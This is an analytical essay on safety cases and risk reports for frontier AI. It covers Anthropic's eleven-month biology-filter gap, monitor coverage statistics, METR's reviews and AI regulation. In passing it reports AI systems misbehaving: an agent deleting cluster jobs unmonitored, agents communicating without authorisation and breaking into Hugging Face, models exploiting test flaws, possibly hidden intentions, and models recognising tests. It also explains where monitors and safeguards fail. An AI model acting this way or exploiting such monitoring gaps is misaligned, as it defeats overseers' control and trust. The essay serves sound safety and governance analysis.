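Anthropic found the gap after publishing its previous risk report in February, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Neither Clubic nor The Next Web explains how the company found it. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

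The check of the red-teaming transcripts is the weak part of this review, because Anthropic thought a malicious contractor could have used a red-teaming job as cover. The check covered 30 of the 378 transcripts and found no misuse, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with misuse in as many as 34 of the 378. Staff could have read them all. The review also depends on how often Sonnet 5 detects harmful content, since nobody read the transcripts it did not flag.

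Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average about 2,700 each, so a patient contractor could have asked for a great deal in short conversations. Anthropic may still be right, since very few people want to build such a weapon, but the risk would then have stayed low because of the contractors it happened to have, rather than because of the safeguards.

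Anthropic also corrected its earlier estimate. The February report had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low" while the gap was still open. Anthropic now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its February rating to "low", or "low but not negligible" in Clubic's account. The rating changed because Anthropic had been wrong about where its safeguards were running, not because the models were more capable than it had thought.

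Throughout those eleven months, Anthropic's policy prohibited help with biological weapons. Its published test results could also have been accurate, because they described how well the filters worked on the traffic that reached them. A reader who checked the policy and the test results would have found nothing wrong. There was also no sudden change to alert anyone, because the gap had existed since Anthropic introduced the filters.

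The biology company's draft has a similar weakness. Contractors using an unfiltered assistant would fall under the draft's third route, running the model without safeguards, but that route's only sub-claim covers theft and misuse by staff. The company has to add a sub-claim that no one else can access the assistant without the filter, and keep checking that it is true.

Anthropic said the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. If someone told him they had got past Anthropic's filters, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route the filters didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak that evaded the filters.

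After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed a second incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biology filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks without the company noticing.

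A response time measured from when the developer learns of a problem can therefore be misleading. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a developer that took one month to respond would keep the risk below the limit only if it noticed within two months that its safeguards had failed. Anthropic's gap affected far fewer people than the simulated failure, but it lasted eleven months.

### How much "no known misuse" proves

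Suppose the biology company reports after six months that it knows of no attempt to use its assistant for a weapon. That could mean that nobody tried, or that the company failed to notice. If its monitor catches a share d of harmful uses, and its chances of catching each one are independent, the chance that it misses all of n cases is:

(1 − d)^n

If a monitor has a 20% chance of detecting each real case (d = 20%), it would miss all of ten cases about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). It would miss all of thirteen cases 5.5% of the time and all of fourteen 4.4% of the time, so detecting none rules out only 14 or more cases at 95% confidence. The table repeats the calculation for other monitors.

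| Share of harmful uses caught | Chance that ten cases all go unseen | What seeing none rules out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost zero | 2 or more cases |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 or more |
| 20% | 11% | 14 or more |
| 5% | 60% | 59 or more |
| 1% | 90% | 299 or more |
| 0.2% | 98% | 1,497 or more |

Some real monitoring has coverage no higher than in the last row. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on that report, says that one of Anthropic's monitors checks 25% of the most consequential actions by its common internal coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in this other traffic. Even if the monitor recognised every harmful transcript it read, it would read only one in 500 there.

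The share of harmful uses a monitor catches is the share of traffic it checks multiplied by the share of harmful uses it detects in that traffic. A monitor that checks 80% of traffic and detects a quarter of the harmful uses there catches 20% overall. This estimate holds only if harmful uses are spread evenly across the traffic. If attackers use only the unchecked traffic, the monitor catches none of them.

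This uncertainty can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking that no misuse attempts and ten attempts are equally likely. If she knows that the monitor catches 20% of attempts, a clean record raises her confidence that there were none to 90%. If she also thinks there is a 50% chance that any attackers are using an unmonitored channel, the chance of missing all ten attempts rises to about 55%, and the same record raises her confidence only to 64%. When a developer announces "no known misuse" without a detection rate, readers know even less, because they have to guess both that rate and the chance that attackers are using an unmonitored channel.

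The company can estimate the detection rate by planting cases. It could pay testers to act out 100 realistic attempts through ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who read the alerts. If the monitor caught 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 13% to 29%. If the true rate were 13%, a clean record would rule out only 22 or more real cases. Planted cases also resemble attacks the company has thought of, so the monitor may do worse against a more inventive attacker.

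Estimating the number of attackers from the cases a monitor finds requires knowing both how many cases it missed and how many were innocent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Scripps News reports that in one 30-day period, the company identified about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity. If its monitoring caught half of such efforts, there would have been about 70, and if it caught a fifth, about 175. Anthropic also could not tell whether the people involved, whom its case studies described as working scientists, intended any harm.

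A monitor can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. Anthropic says it caught several attacks that used stolen accounts only because it looked at requests over time, and it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who chose Anthropic because it would not keep their data would lose that protection on those models. Thirty days may also be too short to detect misuse in biology, where Anthropic expects an attacker to need weeks or months of help.

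### What a limited release can reveal

A developer can learn a good deal by giving a few users access before the public, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reported that the White House had told OpenAI to hold back an earlier model over cyber risks. The government would approve each customer's access during a preview, and OpenAI hoped to release the model to the public a couple of weeks later.

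Suppose the biology company admits 1,000 researchers for ten working days, and each has 20 conversations a day. In those 200,000 conversations, a fault that affects one in 50,000 has a 98% chance of appearing at least once. The researchers would also find requests that the assistant wrongly refuses, and the company could check whether every answer passes through the filter and whether its staff can keep up with the alerts. It could also plant its test cases during the trial, when mistakes are easier to spot because there is little real traffic.

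Two quiet weeks would provide almost no evidence about attackers. If ten in a million members of the public were planning an attack, a random sample of 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including even one. The company also chose the researchers for having a legitimate reason to ask, rather than at random. They know it has their names, and they have little reason to spend a month looking for a jailbreak or to post one on a forum.

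The researchers in the preview are also a poor guide to what novices could do. They ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so they may get far more out of the assistant than a beginner would, but they may also need its help less. The preview therefore doesn't measure how much the assistant would help someone who doesn't know how to work in a laboratory, as in one of the company's attack scenarios.

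Early users may not have the same safeguards as the public. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation and gave Fable 5 filters that cover more subjects. A company can learn what those weights can do from months of use by invited users, but not whether Fable 5's additional filters would hold against the public. An invitation list is also a safeguard that can fail. Contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview, and a company that counted only its approved users would have missed them.

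The biology company should therefore admit more people in stages and run a new red-team test and coverage check at each stage. Moving from 1,000 researchers to 20,000 students changes the kind of user as well as the number, so the results from the researchers may not apply to the students.

### Deciding when to withdraw

Someone has to look for gaps in monitoring, because otherwise the company may discover them only after damage is done. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. No monitor covered the agent, so staff learned of it from the deletions. Outside testers can help because they do not share the company's assumptions about which systems it monitors. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

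The simplest way for the biology company to check its filter's coverage is to send a harmless test prompt through every channel each day, including those for contractors, staff and business customers. The filter should always block this prompt, so an answer would reveal a gap within a day. The company also needs to keep a list of channels and compare it with actual network traffic, because nobody will test a channel they have forgotten.

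An observation is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that, by OpenAI's own account, one of OpenAI's teams saw models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026. Nobody escalated it as significant, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Each incident report therefore needs a deadline and an owner who checks which sub-claim the incident affects. If OpenAI's team had checked this in May, it might have treated the messages as evidence that the test environment was not isolated.

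The company should set the conditions for re-assessment and withdrawal before release, when it does not yet have customers to lose. It could add this to its safety case, again with invented figures:

> We will re-assess this case before we change the model, its tools or the checks on its users. We will also re-assess it within a week if a test prompt gets through any channel, if the monitor catches fewer than 15 of 100 planted cases, or if our red team needs half as long as before to defeat all the safeguards together. Ruth Hallam, our head of biosecurity, or her deputy can close the assistant to the general public at any hour without asking anyone. They must do so if we estimate that more than one attacker in 30 could defeat the safeguards, or if we cannot restore the filter on an open channel within 24 hours. Only the board can reopen it, after reading a revised case.

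The triggers for re-assessment are deliberately easier to reach than those for withdrawal. An unnecessary re-assessment takes a few days of staff time, while closing the assistant could interrupt thousands of students and laboratories. The person in charge would hesitate if closing it were the only option, so the company can make the decision easier by planning smaller steps, such as removing the assistant's most advanced biology skills from free accounts or limiting access to supervised institutes. Neither closure nor these smaller steps work for a model whose weights the company has published, because it cannot switch off other people's copies.

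Naming a person matters because a committee can take a day just to decide whether to meet in an emergency. It doesn't guarantee a quick response, since Hallam might depend on the sales department for her budget or might never have used the switch. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers hold drills before release to practise responding to a new risk and repairing their safeguards. The biology company could run one by secretly turning off the filter on a test channel and timing how long it takes someone to notice, the report to reach Hallam, and Hallam to close the channel.

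## Deciding how much confidence the case deserves

Suppose the biology company has gathered evidence to fill the gaps in its draft and sends the finished safety case to the reviewer. She has to judge how likely the top-level claim is to be true and how bad the consequences would be if it were false, then recommend accepting, restricting or refusing the release.

### Checking the claim before the evidence

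The company's claim covers only attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, so the company needs a separate claim about smaller attacks, and the reviewer asks for one. That claim might start at the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets laws on frontier AI. The framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm.

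She also checks that each term keeps the same meaning throughout the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a checklist of possible defeaters. One is a term such as "uplift" that has a stricter meaning at the top of the argument than further down. If the company's top claim covers any help to an attacker, but its experts recorded only help that saved weeks of work, the case leaves out smaller contributions.

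### Attacking each step

The reviewer then looks for a defeater at every link between evidence and claim, using the checklist as a guide to where to look. The reasoning may be circular, for example if the company designed a test assuming that the model lacked the ability being tested. The testers may have chosen a task that was unusually hard for the model. The case may also ignore how the assistant interacts with other systems.

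Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In this method, an unanswered defeater leaves the affected claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt is small enough to accept. Barrett and colleagues advise dealing first with defeaters that challenge the argument's logic. They rank the rest by how likely each is to be right, how much refuting it would raise confidence, and how little work refuting it would take.

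A document can pass all these checks and still mislead, because the reviewer sees only the evidence the company chose to include. Suppose a sound assistant has a 95% chance of passing a red-team exercise and a flawed one has a 20% chance. The sound assistant is then 4.75 times as likely to pass a single exercise. But if the company ran five independent exercises and reported only one pass, a flawed assistant would have a 67% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). A sound assistant would almost certainly pass at least one, so it is only about 1.5 times as likely to produce the reported pass.

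A reviewer can ask for a list of every test the company ran, including those it abandoned, and for the results from earlier versions of the model. She can also ask which result would have stopped the release. If nobody can name one, the tests probably had little influence on the decision.

### How doubts combine

The company's top claim holds only if five sub-claims are all true. The safeguards must stop most persistent attackers, and the answers that get through must help too little to matter. Ordinary laboratory help must stay within its limit. Only a small vetted group may have access to the unfiltered model, and the company must not have underestimated how many people would attempt an attack. Suppose the reviewer is 95% confident in each sub-claim.

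If the sub-claims are independent, her confidence that all five are true is:

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

If the five sub-claims are not independent, she can still calculate limits. The chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, the sum of the five individual doubts, and at least 5%, the doubt about any single one. Her confidence in all five therefore lies between 75% and 95%. It is 75% if only one sub-claim can fail at a time, and 95% if they all fail together or not at all.

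Barrett and colleagues call the lower limit the "sum of doubts" and the multiplication the "product method". They list independence among the assumptions of both, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit without it. They applied both methods to a small part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its system offline within seven days. This part has seven elements, and by either method a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the whole part.

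Less optimistic figures give a much lower result. Barrett and colleagues assigned invented probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three main steps in the fragment, and between 70% and 90% to its four supporting assumptions. The product method produced 17%. Summing the doubts gave a figure below zero, which they rounded up to zero. Refuting the main doubt about detection raised the 17% only to 25%.

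Shared assumptions can lower or raise the confidence a safety case deserves. Several pieces of evidence for the same claim provide less support together if they share a weakness, as Anthropic's evidence against hidden misalignment does. But if the case needs every one of several sub-claims to be true, a shared weakness leaves a higher chance that they all hold than separate weaknesses of the same size would.

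The reviewer must also check whether her 95% figures already account for doubt about a shared assumption. Suppose she assumed, when giving them, that the model had not recognised the company's tests, but she is only 80% sure of that. The calculation then supports only about 62% confidence (0.8 × 0.77), plus the probability that the model recognised the tests and the sub-claims are true anyway.

Confidence in a claim about risk is different from the risk itself. The figure of 1 in 100,000 belongs to the claim, while the 77% measures how far she trusts the argument for it. Suppose the added risk is exactly 1 in 100,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 10,000 if it is wrong. Her overall estimate of the added risk is:

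0.77 × 0.00001 + 0.23 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00003

That is three times the company's limit, even though she thinks the company is probably right.

### Where the numbers come from and where they fail

Some of the probabilities in a safety case can't be calculated from past records, such as the chance that executives would shut down a profitable system. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate such probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give forecasts, see a summary of one another's answers and revise them. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended when the forecasts were close together or after five rounds.

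The panel first answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the site's human forecasters. The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was right. It gave 71% to the worry that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 67% to the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% to the worry that models may scheme.

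The results varied little over ten runs, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage because an outsider can reproduce them. However, 50 copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. Success at general forecasting is also weak evidence of accuracy on questions inside an AI company. The estimates are more useful for starting a discussion with human experts than for settling it.

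Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that both methods penalise thoroughness, because every additional claim with any doubt attached lowers the total confidence. A company that assigned 95% confidence to the single claim "our safeguards work" would appear more confident than one that split that claim into five parts and examined each. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the total by hand to correct for this, but the adjustment is subjective.

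Barrett and colleagues also found a problem with unfamiliar threats, which the cyber template relies on monitoring to deal with. If doubt remains about the monitoring, the developer must estimate the risk from attacks that nobody has yet imagined. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand unexpected kinds of attack.

They conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby did, that the numbers are most useful for comparisons. The reviewer can see which sub-claim lowers the 77% most and whether another month of red teaming would help more than another uplift trial, although she can't defend 77% as a measurement.

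Executives who decide on a release may never read the full case, so Barrett and colleagues recommend giving them a one-page diagram that rates the evidence, the argument, the agreement among reviewers with different incentives, and the numerical confidence. They advise stating the chance of failure, because people take more risks when told the chance of success. The reviewer should therefore report a 23% chance that the claim is false. They also recommend a signed "sentencing statement" in which an evaluator gives a judgement, lists the doubts explored and describes what evidence would disprove the claim.

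### The objection that authors confirm what they already believe

People who have to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for ways it isn't. The best-known example is the Nimrod, an aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently helped to produce a safety case for the fleet. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He also criticised the project's independent adviser, QinetiQ, for failing to do its job.

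Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She thinks they should look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, makes a similar objection to safety cases for frontier AI. In a passage quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, he expects "bad epistemic effects on researchers", because writing a case makes them look for reasons a model is safe. He would rather they collect evidence about risk. He also worries that some researchers are building tests that would support a safety case if the model passed but would change nobody's plans if it failed.

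Joshua Clymer, who led his team's work on safety cases, had the opposite experience. He told the post's author that working on them had improved his understanding of AI risks and made him think about faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Even so, he thinks risk reports are a better goal for now, because safety cases take more work and policy should concentrate on transparency.

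*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is called a "risk report" because it describes the existing level of risk and does not claim to have met a limit set in advance. This change of name has limited value, because a developer reporting on its own product still has a commercial interest in a low risk rating.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's complaint is an old one in safety engineering, where people call the problem "paper safety". They recommend starting the case during development. That would reduce the bias, because nobody would yet have a product to defend. The Nimrod's safety case, which didn't save the aircraft, came decades after it entered service.

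Barrett and colleagues accept that authors will be biased and propose three rounds of criticism. Members of the team first attack their own argument, for instance by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues from outside the team then look for flaws in it, followed by outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because the prosecutor will argue the other side. They also cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

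The comparison works only if both sides can get the evidence. A court can force a defendant to hand over documents, but a reviewer usually depends on what the developer agrees to share. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics accuse safety cases of giving false assurance. Reviews by opponents are a sensible remedy, but nobody has shown how much of the bias they remove.

The objection applies at least as strongly to lists of prohibited content. A developer that wants a good refusal rate can choose easy prompts, a lenient grader and a low pass mark. Because the developer writes down no argument, critics can challenge only the number. Lists do have two advantages. A short table of refusal rates is less likely to impress readers than 200 pages of diagrams, and an outsider can rerun the prompts. These advantages favour a list when the developer claims only what the test measured. A developer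 that goes on to conclude that the product is safe makes the same unsupported inference as the author of a bad safety case, and writes down less of the reasoning.

### Reviews by the developer, its own critics and outsiders

The developer's safety team knows the system best and can run a new test the same day, but its members may have built the safeguards and may own shares in the company. An internal stress-testing team, whose job is to find flaws, has much of the same access and fewer reasons to defend the work, but it still works for the same company. Outside reviewers are freer to disagree than either team, though they usually have less information.

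Anthropic tried all three in 2025 with its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, but criticised some of the reasoning and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews and thought that more time would have resolved some of the disagreements.

METR saw the full report, samples from the alignment tests and the draft of the internal review. Seeing the draft probably saved time, but it made METR's verdict less than fully independent of the internal one. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training and that training had not penalised it for writing down suspicious thoughts.

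Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR, an outside organization, asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's staff had access to the evidence all along but checked it only after METR asked.

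METR found 17 minor and six significant issues in earlier drafts. After revisions on both sides, it listed nine minor and three significant ones. Two of the three concerned hidden intentions. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't plan deception without writing out its reasoning. METR replied that hiding a goal might be simple enough for the model to do by habit, without written reasoning, and that the model might recognise tests in the same way. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how complex a model's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research or corrupt training data.

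METR was also unconvinced by one of Anthropic's more impressive experiments, in which auditors found misbehaviour that researchers had trained into a model on purpose. METR pointed out that this misbehaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it showed little about whether Anthropic would catch something rarer or subtler.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had caused no such trouble. Its agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion more than the argument for it. METR's objections matter more than its agreement to anyone who wants to apply the same argument to a more capable model.

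METR (2026) accepted the "very low" risk rating in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 but considered several sub-claims weak without further analysis. It was more confident in the rating because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence about the current risk, but it could not have justified the original release because it came afterward.

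### What outsiders cannot see

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic removed details of its data filtering, its training methods and the differences between its models, to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. METR assessed the scope of the cuts, the reasons for them, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's own disagreements. It considered the cuts justified and confirmed that the public version marked each one, which gives readers some assurance about the missing text.

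Access has improved only partly since then. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied five passages missing from the public version of its report (METR, 2026). METR reviewed two versions of the report and described how its reviews differed, so readers can see how the case changed under criticism.

Checking a developer's answers remains difficult. During the pilot, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's responses, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single conversation is weak evidence. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

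Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could read METR's review before publication, but it made no changes. METR understood that the purpose was only to prevent leaks. Still, readers can't tell how often reviewers soften their wording because they hope to be invited back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a later pilot in which the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR called this an improvement but said the pilot was still not designed to provide robust accountability.

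### What an outside test should report

Outside evaluators run tests more often than they review whole arguments. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks them to state which claim a test supports. The test may estimate what a model can do, measure how well safeguards resist attack, or compare models under the same conditions. A set-up that suits one purpose may be wrong for another. For example, giving every model the same simple tools makes the comparison fair but may hide what the best model could do with better tools.

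OpenAI also wants testers to describe the exact system, its tools and safeguards, the effort they allowed, and their checks for misleading results. In one AISI cyber test, raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. A report that gave only the result at 10 million tokens would have understated the danger.

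Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After people read the records of the test runs and removed successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours.

A check can make a good result harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those cases and in none of the comparison cases, and a reviewer would want both figures.

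The guidance is useful, although it comes from a company whose products the testers examine. OpenAI asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding tool, which is sensible if customers use the model that way. The guidance doesn't settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, the subject on which METR and Anthropic disagreed most. A tester can also follow every recommendation without asking whether the result justifies releasing the product, so someone still has to review the argument for release.

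### What the rules demand in December 2026

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a safety case. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must explain to regulators why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable. OpenAI promises in its governance framework, written partly to meet the code, to document that justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold". The code calls for both, but the public may never see all of what companies submit.

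California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report summarising their risk assessments for each new frontier model. A developer can meet both requirements without arguing that the remaining risk is low enough.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit adds an outside check, but its value depends on what the auditor has to assess. Confirming that the biology company followed its own policy does not show that the policy prevents attacks. To show that, the auditor would also have to examine the argument that it does.

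In October 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal law that would go further. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models regularly. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. As reported, the government would have to find such a risk before blocking a release, so developers would not have to prove that their models are safe.

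OpenAI's proposal of 30 November puts that burden on developers. Anews reported that OpenAI wants them to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. That would require an argument, and earlier than the other rules do. But the proposal is a call for other companies to make the same commitment and has no legal force. OpenAI said its pause in September had been costly, and that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals.

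| Rule or proposal | Status | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to a binding law | An argument that the risk is acceptable |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | A published policy and disclosure about each model |
| Illinois's audits | From 2028 | Access for an outside check |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | Test results, published findings and access for evaluators |
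| OpenAI's November proposal | Proposal to other developers | An argument that safeguards are sufficient, before building |

### Accepting, restricting or refusing

A developer can meet these requirements and still leave the reviewer with a 23% chance that its claim is false. That is far above the 1% limit that applies if releasing a dangerous assistant is 99 times as bad as restricting a safe one. If the five sub-claims are independent, she would need about 99.8% confidence in each to accept the public release (0.998^5 ≈ 0.99).

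More testing is unlikely to get the company that far, but the company can change the structure of the argument. If either of two safeguards would prevent an attack on its own, and each has a 90% chance of working, at least one will work 99% of the time, provided they fail independently. The company could also remove a sub-claim by dropping the feature that makes it necessary, such as free accounts for people it can't identify.

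The reviewer can accept the case if the remaining doubt is small enough for the harm at stake. She should recommend a restricted release when most of the doubt comes from particular users or abilities that the company can exclude, provided that it has evidence for the narrower claim. If an unanswered defeater would affect even the restricted version, or if the company withholds evidence that could change the answer, she should recommend refusal. For the biology assistant, her statement might read:

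> I do not accept the case for a public release. I put the chance that its main claim is false at about 23%, and most of my doubt is about persistent attackers and about the assistant giving ordinary laboratory help to people the company cannot identify. I would accept a six-month release to staff at supervised institutes, because the company has shown me that its identity checks work and that the institutes supervise what their staff do with the assistant. I have read the records of every red-team exercise, including the two the company left out of its summary. I could not check its estimate of how many people attempt attacks. I would withdraw my approval if testers posing as institute staff obtained accounts, or if the filter failed on any channel those staff can use.
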